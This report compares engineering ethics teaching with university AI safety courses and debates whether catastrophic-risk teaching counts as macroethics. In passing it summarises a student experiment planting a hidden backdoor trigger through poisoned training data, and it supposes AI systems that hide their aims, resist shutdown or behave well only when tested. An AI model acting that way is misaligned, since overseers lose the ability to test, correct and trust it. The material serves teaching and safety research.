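A stronger test would compare trained and untrained engineers who were otherwise similar and had not chosen whether to be trained. ABET's change of criteria around 2000 comes a little closer to this, because it changed what whole cohorts had to study. Graduates of 2004 rated their own understanding of ethics and of the effects of engineering decisions more highly than earlier graduates had. But self-ratings may not reflect what graduates learned, and other things about engineering degrees changed in the same years. Neither study shows whether training in microethics leads engineers to take part in macroethical decisions.

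### Students of AI and robotics

The most recent evidence comes from people who are about to build AI systems. Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026), in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, surveyed master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield University in the UK between 2023 and 2025. They invited 161 students and 98 replied. None had taken a first degree at Cranfield, which has no undergraduates, and about two-thirds came from other countries. The answers therefore reflect teaching at many universities. Some of the main results were as follows:

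| | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Think it important to reflect on the ethics of new technologies | 83% |
| Would definitely speak out about an ethical problem in a technology they were developing | 60% |
| Had never taken a course focused on ethics | 41% |
| Had read an engineering code of ethics | 34% |
| Believe they will follow their professional code | 79.3% |
| Believe practising engineers can realistically be expected to follow theirs at all times | 48.3% |
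| Think engineers have a duty to inform the public about the implications of their technologies | 84.3% |

Many of these students were evidently promising to follow a code they had not read. They also expected more of themselves than of other engineers. A further 31.6% said they would "probably" speak out, but saying so in an anonymous survey carries no risk. Some students recognised the difficulty in their written comments, mentioning pressure from managers, the pursuit of profit and the weak position of an individual in a hierarchy. Conlon wants courses to cover structural obstacles of this sort.

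The applied AI students had taken fewer ethics courses than the robotics students, yet they were more confident that they would follow a professional code. This pattern would be worrying if it held elsewhere, because AI developers have no licensing system. However, Oostveen and Eimontaite compared the groups on many questions, and a few differences of this size could appear by chance. The sample is also small, and only ten of the replies came from the 2025 round.

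Concern about macroethics was common among the students, even though formal teaching was patchy. More than half often read news articles about ethics, and 57.8% frequently discussed ethical issues with fellow students or colleagues. About 40% had a moral objection to some technology in AI or robotics, such as autonomous weapons, surveillance, the replacement of human workers, or products that manipulate people's emotions, like an "AI girlfriend". A few objected to AI that could surpass human abilities. They raised this unprompted, since the question asked only whether they objected to any technology. Oostveen and Eimontaite regard such systems as hypothetical and far off, and they treat these answers as a sign of anxiety about losing control.

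## What university courses on AI safety contain

Courses on AI safety generally treat AI that could surpass human abilities as something to prepare for now. Their public syllabuses show roughly how much of the teaching is about the engineer, society, or neither.

Three of the five programmes compared here are university courses in computer science. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) is a graduate course that Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025. Stanford's *CS 120* (2025) ran in the same term and is more introductory, with an optional recap of machine learning in the first week. Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) is an advanced seminar in which students debate research papers. The fourth programme, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), is an eight-week reading group run by a student organisation at MIT. The fifth is a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks,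 who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks calls safety a "societal challenge" as well as a problem for machine learning.

These programmes were selected and are not a representative sample. The four taught ones are all at wealthy American universities, and courses elsewhere may have quite different proportions. Courses may also depart from their syllabuses. At Harvard, Barak postponed the material on catastrophic risks by three weeks after a group exercise overran.

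### Sorting the sessions

None of the programmes divides its own material into micro and macro. The counts below put each session or chapter into the category that it mainly examines, judging by its title, its stated questions and its readings:

- The AI system: how models behave, what they may become able to do, and how to train, test and control them.
- The practitioner: what an individual researcher or engineer should do at work.
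- The organisation: how a company or public agency sets its policies and checks its work.
- Society: law, war, the economy, and relations between competing companies or states.

The last three categories come from the earlier question of who acts, and they include Davis's middle level. The first category is needed because many sessions are not about anyone's decision. A session split about evenly between two categories counts as half in each. Introductions, technical background, project work and sessions without a clear topic are not sorted.

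| Programme | AI system | Practitioner | Organisation | Society | Unsorted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Stanford | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 20 |
| Princeton University | 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| MAIA | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Hendrycks (chapters) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

In the four taught programmes, 33 of the 43 sorted sessions are mainly about the AI system. Typical subjects are jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check). Some of these sessions also raise political questions. Princeton's class on oversight included the question "Whose values?", but most of the suggested papers were about methods for training and testing models.

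The sessions on society cover topics ranging from regulation to military uses of AI. At Princeton, one class dealt with the concentration of power, regulation and liability. Product liability was one of Herkert's examples of macroethics. The suggested readings for the class included Gabriel Weil's paper on using tort law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and Lina Khan's article on Amazon and competition law. Harvard had a class on military and surveillance uses, including autonomous weapons and the danger of AI escalating a conflict. Stanford gave half a session to governance and a guest lecture to social-choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences into a joint decision. In 2024, a year earlier, it had given governance a full guest lecture.

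The only entry under "practitioner" is MAIA's unit on research and careers, which fits that category only loosely. The unit covers how empirical research works, which alignment problems people are studying, and how to find a job in the field. Its description does not mention what a researcher owes to colleagues, an employer or the public. None of the five programmes lists a session on codes of ethics, whistleblowing, or what to do when a manager overrules a failed safety test, though teachers and guests may have discussed these topics in class.

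Princeton's class of 5 March 2025 was the hardest session to classify. In the first part, guest speaker Barak explained deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. That part is clearly about the AI system. The second part was a debate on the wider context in which people use AI. Students could choose papers on topics such as language models in military decisions or an algorithm that helps staff at a child-maltreatment hotline decide which calls to investigate.

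The questions set for that debate fall into three categories. Practitioners have to decide how an understanding of society should change the design of an algorithm. Organisations have to decide which deployments are risky, as a child-welfare agency must before it buys a screening tool. Whether government uses of AI differ from private ones is a question for society. The table lists the session as half system and half organisation, since an agency or a company usually decides where to deploy a model. Another reader could reasonably move the second half to society.

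Harvard's counts are the least certain, because three of the seven sessions under "AI system" could be classified differently. One is on model specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies write these, so the session might count as organisational. Another is on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, but much of its reading list is about economic growth. The title of the third, "Emotional Reliance and Persuasion", suggests a class on how AI affects its users, but the only topics listed are regulation, standards and audits, which may be left over from an earlier plan. Moving all three would leave four sessions on the AI system and seven on organisations and society. Princeton's count is more certain, because all seven whole sessions in its "AI system" column are plainly technical.

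### Aims and practice at Harvard

Barak (2025), in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, told prospective students that the course would focus on the technical side of getting good outcomes from AI, particularly on avoiding catastrophe. He chose measurement and scale as its two themes. AI developers have repeatedly found that they can improve whatever they can measure, but unsafe behaviour such as cheating is hard to define and therefore hard to measure. For scale, students were to consider whether each danger and each remedy would get better or worse as models grew.

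He also listed 19 questions that the course might cover, including how to detect signs of catastrophic risk in advance, whether safety conflicts with capability, and how AI will affect warfare and individual freedoms. None of the questions was about how a researcher should behave. Barak's earlier post *Call for suggestions* had mentioned bias, arms races and social upheaval, along with lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. The final schedule has no session devoted to those other fields, although the class on security drew on older problems in software.

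Much of the students' work was experimental. Applicants had to reproduce a version of a study on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. During the term, groups of volunteers ran small experiments and presented them in class. In the week on model specifications, students also wrote their own, which gave them some practice in setting rules.

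The final projects were more technical than the lectures. Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) summarises 19 of them, and nearly all test how models behave or ways to detect and change that behaviour. In one, students trained 175 copies of a model on data containing different amounts of "poisoned" text, to see how much was needed to plant a hidden trigger. The trigger worked half the time when about 3.6% of the data was poisoned.

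In another project, five models drafted legal complaints of the kind that people without a lawyer might file. The share of invented case law ranged from 5% to over 30%, and most of the complaints cited cases, real or invented, for points those cases did not support. These results are useful evidence about the models, but the project also had an obvious social side. A student could have gone on to ask whether courts should accept such documents, or who should compensate a person whose case fails because of one. The summary does not mention either question.

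### What Harvard's students thought

In Harvard's course evaluation (2025), 44 of the 65 enrolled students (68%) responded. The 35 who rated the course as a whole gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 32 who answered whether the course had affected their plans for study or work, 18 chose "quite a bit" or "very much so", and only one chose "not at all".

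These students had applied and completed demanding homework to get in, so many were probably already interested in AI safety. One wrote that the course had strengthened an existing wish to work in the field. The evaluation measured satisfaction and influence but did not test what students knew about ethics or alignment.

One student said the course had clarified how technical research relates to social and policy concerns. Another found the lectures on societal impacts especially speculative and wanted more technical training. A third took some risks of misalignment more seriously than before, but still expected most of the harm to come from job losses, scams and cyberattacks.

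The harshest critic wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". This student wanted more time to question the guest speakers and thought that recording the lectures for YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Of the 29 students who answered, 27 said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint, because students who broadly agree with a speaker have little reason to feel uncomfortable.

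The complaint is more serious because Barak also works for OpenAI. He disclosed this in the syllabus as a potential conflict of interest and invited students with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the university administration. He added that he would count it as a success if graduates went to work on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors. A few weeks into term, Barak (2025) wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he was trying to get speakers from different places but found it easier to get them from OpenAI, whose methods he also knew best. He was not yet sure how well he was handling the problem.

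The schedule suggests that he was partly successful. Guests came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research as well as OpenAI. However, the only guest listed for the session on content policies worked on product policy at OpenAI, and the only guest listed for the session on economic impacts was OpenAI's chief economist. The company has a direct interest in how people think about both subjects, so these were probably the classes that most needed an outside speaker.

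The clearest example of microethics in the Harvard syllabus is the note disclosing the instructor's conflict of interest, because such disclosure is a standard duty in professional ethics. The note would have made a good case for discussing whether disclosure is enough, or what else a teacher in that position should do.

### Ethics in the Hendrycks textbook

Organisations and society take up a larger share of the Hendrycks book than of the taught programmes. It has three parts, on societal-scale risks, safety, and ethics and society. The opening chapter divides catastrophic risks into four groups, and Hendrycks matches each one loosely with a later chapter:

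| Source of risk | Later chapter |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as bioterrorism | Governance |
| Races between companies or armed forces | Collective Action Problems |
| Accidents and poor safety culture in organisations | Safety Engineering |
| Rogue AI that escapes human control | Single-Agent Safety |

Only the last of these is mainly about how an AI system behaves. The chapter on safety engineering applies ideas from older industries to AI companies. One is the separation of duties, which prevents anyone from controlling a critical process alone. Another is the Swiss cheese model, in which an organisation has several layers of protection, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Anyone who has studied the Challenger disaster in an engineering ethics class would find this familiar.

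The chapter on collective action uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its basic example is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two AI companies might each choose between testing a model thoroughly and releasing it early. A company that releases early while its rival is still testing takes customers from that rival. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, but each would rather both tested than both released early. Both could release early even if their engineers were honest. The governance chapter covers possible remedies, including liability law, targeted taxes, international agreements and controls on the computing power needed to train models.

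"Ethics" in the title refers to the values in the machine rather than the conduct of those who build it. The chapter called "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics" is about what goals people should give to AI systems. It covers fairness, wellbeing, happiness and how a machine could act when moral theories disagree. The detailed table of contents has no heading for codes of ethics, professional duties or whistleblowing, which a reader coming from engineering ethics could easily expect.

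Hendrycks also leaves out many present harms, including misinformation, invasions of privacy and environmental damage. He writes that others already cover them well, and he prefers to concentrate on new risks that are large and sometimes irreversible. That is a reasonable way to limit a long book, but a course based on the book alone would miss much of what AI ethics courses usually teach.

Other teachers may use only some of Hendrycks's book. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a shared graduate course in Canada, lists it as a suggested reading, along with Barak's lecture notes. Its weekly topics include safety guarantees for neural networks and mathematical models of goal-directed behaviour. Students could read Hendrycks on both topics without reading the chapter on governance.

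### A general course and a wider analysis

Courses for students of all subjects spend much less time on AI safety. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Xu, Procko and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the University of Texas at Austin that requires no programming experience. The course lasts 14 weeks, and week 13 is on "AI Alignment and Existential Threats". Most of the other weeks are on how AI works, from robotics to language models, while bias, misinformation and the effects on jobs get a week each.

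In the first five weeks of this course, students watch videos on ethical theories, professional codes of ethics and AI guidelines from around the world, and write short essays on cases such as the use of AI for public surveillance. For the final project, each student investigates one AI tool, assesses a significant risk in depth, and proposes technical improvements and other ways to reduce the harm. In a survey at the end, 181 students rated the importance of each part of the course. The ethics videos scored 4.12 out of 5, and the videos on AI concepts scored 4.15.

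The codes appear in week 4, alongside robotics, and the schedule lists no ethics topic for the week on alignment. A student could therefore read about engineers' duties in the first month and about existential threats in the last without seeing any connection. The instructor may have drawn one in the weekly live discussion, where students' comments shaped the class. The final project probably also draws attention away from catastrophic risk, because a product already in use is easier to investigate than a system nobody has built yet.

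In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) examined whether AI courses connect technical systems, harms to society and "workforce competencies", meaning skills such as communication, stakeholder reasoning and responsible innovation. They started with three courses at their own university, then searched a public collection of 335 for others. So far they have confirmed 16 as relevant and analysed six in depth. For each course, they noted which systems, harms and competencies it covered and whether it connected them.

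Zare and colleagues excluded any course that did not engage with effects on society, so all six courses dealt with harms such as bias, surveillance and the loss of jobs. The courses handled these harms differently. Technically strong courses tended to explain how a harm arises, but paid less attention to how organisations use or govern the system. Courses with more social criticism often discussed harms at length without fully explaining the technology behind them. A student who took one of each might learn how a hiring algorithm becomes biased and why biased hiring is unjust, but still not know what to change.

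The competencies were the weakest part. Teachers often expected students to pick them up through projects and presentations, but seldom named or assessed them. These skills are broader than professional ethics, but they are the closest the analysis comes to the practitioner's own conduct, which is also nearly absent from the five AI safety programmes. The comparison is limited because Zare and colleagues' study is work in progress on six courses, none specifically about AI safety, and catastrophic risk is not among the harms they report. They found the system, the harm and the skills best connected in courses where a single case or project covered all three.

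## Whether teaching about catastrophic AI risk counts as macroethics

The AI safety programmes compared above mostly cover how AI systems behave, but they do so because that behaviour could endanger whole societies. A teacher could reasonably call such a course macroethics. It could also be classed as technical design, which, like structural analysis, is not a branch of ethics, or as part of safety engineering, an older field with its own methods.

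### The case for macroethics

Herkert's definition of macroethics covers collective responsibility and society's decisions about technology. *A Holistic Approach to Quantum Ethics Education* (2023), which applies microethics and macroethics to quantum technology, adds a practical test by defining macroethical issues as those "best addressed at the community level".

Catastrophic AI risk seems to count as a macroethical issue. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that existential safety involves many present and future stakeholders, which makes it hard for any single researcher to pursue. They also wrote that a dangerous AI system could come into use because its developers don't recognise how powerful or misaligned it is, because they fail to coordinate with one another, or because someone releases it on purpose. Better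 technical work could help developers recognise misalignment, but it would do much less to stop a group that knew the danger and went ahead. Critch and Krueger's list of hazardous social conditions includes unsafe races between developers, which no single engineer can end.

Stoor reaches a similar view about school teaching in *Technology Education and Existential Risk*. Technology is a compulsory subject in Sweden, and its curriculum already asks pupils to assess how technological choices affect individuals, society and the environment. Stoor treats existential risk as the most extreme of these effects. He distinguishes direct teaching, which mentions existential risk, from indirect teaching, which prepares pupils to think about it without mentioning it. An indirect lesson might cover how nuclear weapons changed society, or how governments have used knowledge of industrial learning curves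 to speed up the development of solar power. He leans towards indirect teaching because direct teaching is more likely to cause controversy, and he warns that premature changes to the curriculum could do more harm than good.

Stoor also gave pupils aged 14 and 15 a thought experiment, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a nuclear war kills almost everyone and the last survivors later die too. Of the 93 pupils who returned the question, 47 answered that the deaths of the last survivors would be much worse than the war. Thirty-eight thought that the war was much worse or that the two were comparable, and eight gave no clear answer. All the pupils attended one academically strong international school, so the result shows only that some teenagers find it reasonable to rank the last deaths as much worse.

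A pupil who answers this question has thought about how bad extinction would be, but not about who should prevent it. Stoor's scale has the same weakness because it measures the size of an effect, and Davis gives good reasons not to define macroethics by size. The solar power lesson is a better example of macroethics, even though it never mentions extinction, because it teaches pupils how a society can steer a technology.

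### The case for technical design

Much of AI safety began as philosophy and then became a set of engineering problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this change to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five research problems. These were harmful side effects, safe exploration, scalable oversight, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure) and robustness to distributional shift (coping with conditions that differ from those in training).

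A student can work on any of these problems without facing an ethical question, just as a structural engineering student can calculate the load on a bridge. People may die if the calculation is wrong, but nobody calls a structural analysis course an ethics course for that reason. The student also does the calculation after someone has decided to build a bridge there.

Some definitions of AI safety also start from a system that somebody is building or has already built. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts one that it describes as dominant in the safety frameworks of leading developers. This definition covers research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, but it does not mention deciding against building such systems.

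The omission matters because of how the argument for catastrophic risk works. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argues that people could build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that they may do so fairly soon. Unless they make sure that the machine's goals match human values, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. Häggström concludes that people risk disaster if they keep building more capable systems without solving alignment.

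People could avoid that disaster by solving alignment or by stopping work on more capable systems, at least for a time. A purely technical course teaches only how to solve alignment. Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to AI safety, reported a growing feeling in large parts of the field that alignment work is no longer enough and that progress in AI capabilities may need to be slowed. A student could do excellent work on supervising AI systems without ever considering whether to slow that progress.

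However, the comparison with bridges makes alignment look more technical than it is. Structural engineers work to building codes and safety margins that engineers and public bodies agreed on long ago, so students find many of the value judgements already made. Alignment researchers have far fewer agreed standards. To make a system do what people want, they need some view about whose wishes should prevail when people disagree, and Critch and Krueger devote a chapter to objectives that involve several stakeholders. Alignment researchers are therefore helping to set standards while they design the systems. A teacher who points this out has started to teach macroethics, but students who simply optimise the score an exercise supplies may not notice the value judgements behind it.

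### The case for safety engineering

Safety engineers identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is a natural extension of this work. They reviewed published research to test the common idea that the field is mainly about existential risk.

They searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also looked for related papers starting from 11 influential ones. The database search found 2,666 papers, and the second method found 117. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383, about one in seven.

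Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that cause a system to make mistakes. Other large groups dealt with a lack of monitoring and with systems whose designers had misunderstood the requirements. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on machines that resist correction and a few papers directly about existential risk. The most common contribution was a new algorithm with experiments to test it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare research on noisy data with reliability engineering, and research on controlling agents in uncertain environments with control theory, which engineers already use to keep complex systems stable.

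The review is good evidence that researchers do a great deal of safety work unrelated to extinction, but weaker evidence of what share of all safety work this makes up. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and largely left out company research, preprints and the online forums where people often discuss catastrophic risk, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. The search term "robust" may also have affected the proportions, since machine-learning researchers use it for almost any method that copes with messy data. Papers had to state a clear need for safe AI to be included, which probably removed many irrelevant ones, but plenty of work on noise likely remained.

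In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) agree that catastrophe should not define AI safety, but they also reject defining it by engineering methods. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, which includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation as well as catastrophic risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against defining AI safety by catastrophic risk, partly because small and large harms can have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. Most technical researchers also experiment on existing models, and their methods often apply to small harms as well as large ones. Under the definition, if two papers reported similar experiments, only the one that claimed to help with future systems would count as AI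 safety. In practice, the researchers who make that claim already believe in catastrophic risk, so the definition can exclude useful work by everyone else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that it could let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

They reject the engineering definition because it leaves out work that engineers' methods don't suit. Examples are philosophical research on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and a proposal to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. A department that treated AI safety purely as safety engineering might therefore drop governance, the part closest to macroethics.

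Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that their broad definition would reduce harm most effectively. They imagine a research community that chooses projects only by how much harm each would prevent, and compare it with communities that also insist on catastrophic risks or engineering methods. Defining the first community this way almost guarantees that it will prevent the most harm. Real researchers can't rank every possible project, and specialists who share methods may get more done than a broader group. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their definition would take priority away from catastrophic risk. They reply that such work would keep its priority if it deserved it on its merits, though they suspect that it would not. Their argument is about the boundaries of a research field, so a university can still offer a course on catastrophic risk alone, much as it can offer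 one on earthquakes without implying that fires are not a danger.

Even the broad definition leaves out much of macroethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that research on power and legitimacy is not naturally described as harm reduction, and that accountability serves justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A course entirely about preventing harm could therefore miss what Ferdman and Ratti call political questions, such as who authorised a rule that applies to a whole city.

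Safety engineering does involve more social questions than a list of technical methods suggests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. AI researchers have recently borrowed the idea, but usually to argue that a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues think this starts too late. Aerospace engineers base their confidence in an aircraft's safety on the careful decisions they made throughout its development, as well as on its not crashing in tests. Similarly, before development begins, an AI developer should consider whether to use a new design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

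Students who learned safety engineering in this way would come close to asking whether anyone should build the system at all. But a safety case assumes that some level of risk is acceptable. If a failure could harm people unconnected to the developer, somebody has to decide whether the developer may accept that risk on their behalf. Engineers can estimate the risk, but that doesn't give them the authority to make the decision.

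### Mitcham's criticism of Ord

In *Engineering Existential Risks*, the philosopher Carl Mitcham (2021) approaches existential risk from within engineering ethics. He writes that engineers have mostly treated risk as limited to particular projects, places or people. Nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer broke that assumption. Chemical engineers had invented the refrigerant Freon, and they developed a replacement when its effects became known. Dealing with the problem required both the replacement and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which took political work among many countries.

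Mitcham mainly discusses *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord on existential risks, including those from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI. Mitcham complains that Ord writes about technology but neglects engineering, the activity that produces it, and the word "engineering" does not appear in the book's index.

An index is weak evidence, and by Mitcham's own account Ord's chapters are full of things that engineers make. But the choice between "technology" and "engineers" affects who seems to be responsible, because engineers have codes of ethics and can turn down jobs. Ord writes that "we" should promote the responsible deployment and governance of new technologies. Mitcham replaces "we" with "engineers", which turns a duty of humanity into a duty of one profession. In Herkert's terms, this moves the sentence from the social frame to the professional one. The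 change makes it clearer who should act, but it leaves out the legislators, investors and voters whom Ord's "we" included.

The title of Mitcham's paper means both that engineers can create existential risks and that they can work to reduce them. On Mitcham's reading, Ord's position implies that the remedy for dangerous engineering is more engineering. Alignment research fits this description, since the companies that build the most capable AI systems also employ many of the people who try to make them safe. Mitcham thinks that engineers may also need to show restraint. Ord suggests that humanity could press "more lightly on the accelerator", and Mitcham draws on an article by Michael Davis about nuclear waste for a professional duty that would have this effect.

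### Davis on Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to store 77,000 metric tons of highly radioactive waste in 40 miles of tunnels under Yucca Mountain in the Nevada desert. It spent $9 billion before abandoning the project in 2011. The designers aimed to keep the waste safe for at least 10,000 years, although it would remain dangerous for about a million. Davis (2019), in *Temporal Limits on What Engineers Can Plan*, asks whether engineers can plan that far ahead and still be doing engineering.

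Anyone can plan for the distant future, but Davis asks what engineers can plan "as such", meaning within the shared training and methods that make them engineers. In his view, the things they build last because other engineers look after them. Workers have to clean and paint the Brooklyn Bridge's steel cables every few years to prevent rust, and engineers had to rearrange its lanes for cars. Engineers also prefer to move gradually from laboratory tests to pilots to ordinary use, and they keep watching for problems afterwards. As far as Davis knew, they had never tried to build anything meant to stay useful for even a few centuries, so a plan for 10,000 years is far outside their experience.

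This leaves engineers with a dilemma. They could try to guarantee that qualified engineers will always maintain the repository. That would require at least one engineering school with secure funding, a professor of "repository science", enough students each year, and employers to hire them, all for centuries. Engineers don't know how to design institutions like that. Or they could make the repository simple enough to survive without engineers, perhaps as rows of holes filled with waste and covered with earth. Davis thinks this would resemble the Great Pyramid more than anything engineers have built, and it would hardly need engineers.

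He concludes that engineers can plan only as far ahead as they can reasonably expect suitable engineers to be present, which is two or three generations. Most engineering codes tell members to work only within their competence, and the paramountcy clause bars them from attempting work they don't know how to do well just because an employer asks. Engineers should therefore refuse to work on a project like Yucca Mountain, or limit their part to something they can do well, such as storing the waste safely for two or three generations until somebody finds a better solution.

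Practice in the nuclear industry casts some doubt on this limit. *Climate Considerations in Long-Term Safety Assessments for Nuclear Waste Repositories* describes a safety assessment for a planned Swedish repository that covers a million years. The assessors test the design against a range of possible climates, including strong global warming, deep permafrost and thick ice sheets, rather than predicting which will occur. According to *Consideration on the Intergenerational Ethics on Uranium Waste Disposal*, the International Atomic Energy Agency holds that safety over very long periods does not depend on institutions looking after a site. Both approaches accept the second side of Davis's dilemma and plan for a future without caretakers. Davis could reply that these planners have stepped outside engineering, but then the dispute is partly about what to call them. Such an assessment also doesn't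 prove that the repository will work.

Refusal has a downside too, because the waste already exists. Davis suggests storing it for a few generations, which is close to what US law calls monitored retrievable storage. *Reversible Experiments* notes that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 did not treat such storage as a complete alternative to burying the waste permanently. Davis agrees that society must find a safe solution for at least 10,000 years, but he thinks engineers are responsible only for the part within their competence.

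Davis also gives several reasons to doubt that his argument condemns the engineers who built the first nuclear power plants. They did not usually study the whole life of what they built, for example, and the profession had not agreed that "the public" included future generations. They may also have had good reason to expect a quicker solution for the waste, such as sending it into the sun.

### Whether Davis's limit applies to AI

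Davis does not apply his limit to AI, and Mitcham recommends it only for risky engineering in general. The application to AI that follows is this report's own.

Taken literally, a limit of two or three generations rules out very little AI development. Companies usually replace a model within a few years, so nobody needs to maintain one for a century. The danger may also come soon. Häggström wrote in 2024 that many estimates of when AI could rival humans for control had shrunk from decades to less than ten years. Davis's limit concerns how long a product has to work, so it doesn't cover an existential catastrophe merely because the harm would be permanent. A bridge designed to last 50 years can also do permanent harm by killing people.

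Davis's reason for the limit is more useful than the number of years. Engineers can plan reliably because competent people will be there to inspect the product and correct its faults. With nuclear waste, those people may be gone in a century. With a very capable AI system, they could be there from the first day and still fail, because they might not understand the system's work well enough to judge it, or because the system might hide its aims and resist being switched off. If Davis's reasoning is sound, the limit depends on oversight rather than a fixed number of years, and engineers should not take on a system whose safety depends on supervision that nobody can provide.

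Alignment researchers could reply that they are trying to extend that limit in small steps, as Davis recommends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a technique called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task where an AI system knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the system, and the expert checks the result. This is rather like a pilot project for supervising systems that know more than anyone. But engineers can usually trust a pilot project because something like a bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. If an AI system behaved well only during tests, the results would be much less useful.

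Nuclear waste remains even if engineers refuse to work on a repository, but a dangerous AI system would not exist if everyone able to build it refused. This difference also strengthens the case for refusal in AI. A single refusal would achieve less, since the company could hire someone else or a competitor could go ahead. The duty would therefore work best if many developers accepted it together.

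It is unclear whether AI developers have such a duty now. Davis does not count software engineering as part of the engineering profession, although he thinks the two could merge. The duties in engineering codes may therefore not bind most people who train AI models, and these developers might have to adopt a similar rule of their own.

Davis's argument would also leave open the largest question, whether society should go ahead with a project. He classes the duty to refuse as meso-ethics and the government's decision to build Yucca Mountain as macro-ethics. Engineers who say a project is beyond their competence give the public an important reason to hesitate, but they haven't shown that society should abandon it.

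### A verdict on each part of the teaching

Technical alignment is mostly design work. Students who learn to detect reward hacking or to train a model to follow written rules are learning how to build a system well. The work becomes macroethics when they ask whose intentions the system should follow and who is entitled to decide. Since technical sessions dominated the taught programmes, most of what those programmes teach is probably not macroethics, even though fear of catastrophe motivates it.

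Evaluation practice belongs mainly to safety engineering. A student who designs a test for dangerous abilities is identifying hazards, as engineers do in older industries. Whether to report a failed test is a microethical question, while a company's rules on who may overrule the testers fall at Davis's middle level. A class takes up macroethics when it asks how much risk the public should have to accept, and whether a developer should be allowed to evaluate its own systems.

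Governance most clearly counts as macroethics, because it concerns laws, treaties and the institutions that make them. But a lecture that only lists the current rules would be closer to compliance training. Students have to judge whether the rules are good and who should have a say in them. They should also consider questions of power and legitimacy that remain even when a system causes no harm, which a course defined as being about preventing catastrophe may leave out.

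The choice to build is a macroethical issue under Herkert's definition, because it is a decision about technology that affects everyone. It is also a microethical one, since each researcher has to decide whether to take part. Of the four parts, a technical course can skip this one most easily, because every exercise in aligning a model starts with a model that somebody has already chosen to build.

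## What students miss when ethics is about individual conduct

Engineering ethics courses rely mostly on codes of ethics and case studies, which prepare students for situations where one person is about to do something wrong, such as leaving a failed test out of a report on a new AI model. But an AI company could also do great harm while everyone in it follows the code, and students who have practised only on individual dilemmas may not see how this could happen.

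### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands, which came up earlier with the navigation app. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) wrote about government policies, to which many officials contribute. When a policy goes wrong, people usually blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by asking whether that official's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether the official acted freely and knowingly.

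An invented example shows how this test can fail. An AI company releases a model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. One team had measured the model's hacking skills and reported a moderate risk, on the assumption that filters would block dangerous requests. Another team had designed the filters for an earlier, weaker version of the model. A manager read both teams' reports, found them reassuring and approved the release. Both teams and the manager helped cause the harm, but none of them knew that the filters no longer matched the model.

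*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses climate change as its example and defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A later book by van de Poel and others, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, defines it more strictly. The problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any one member responsible (quoted in a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

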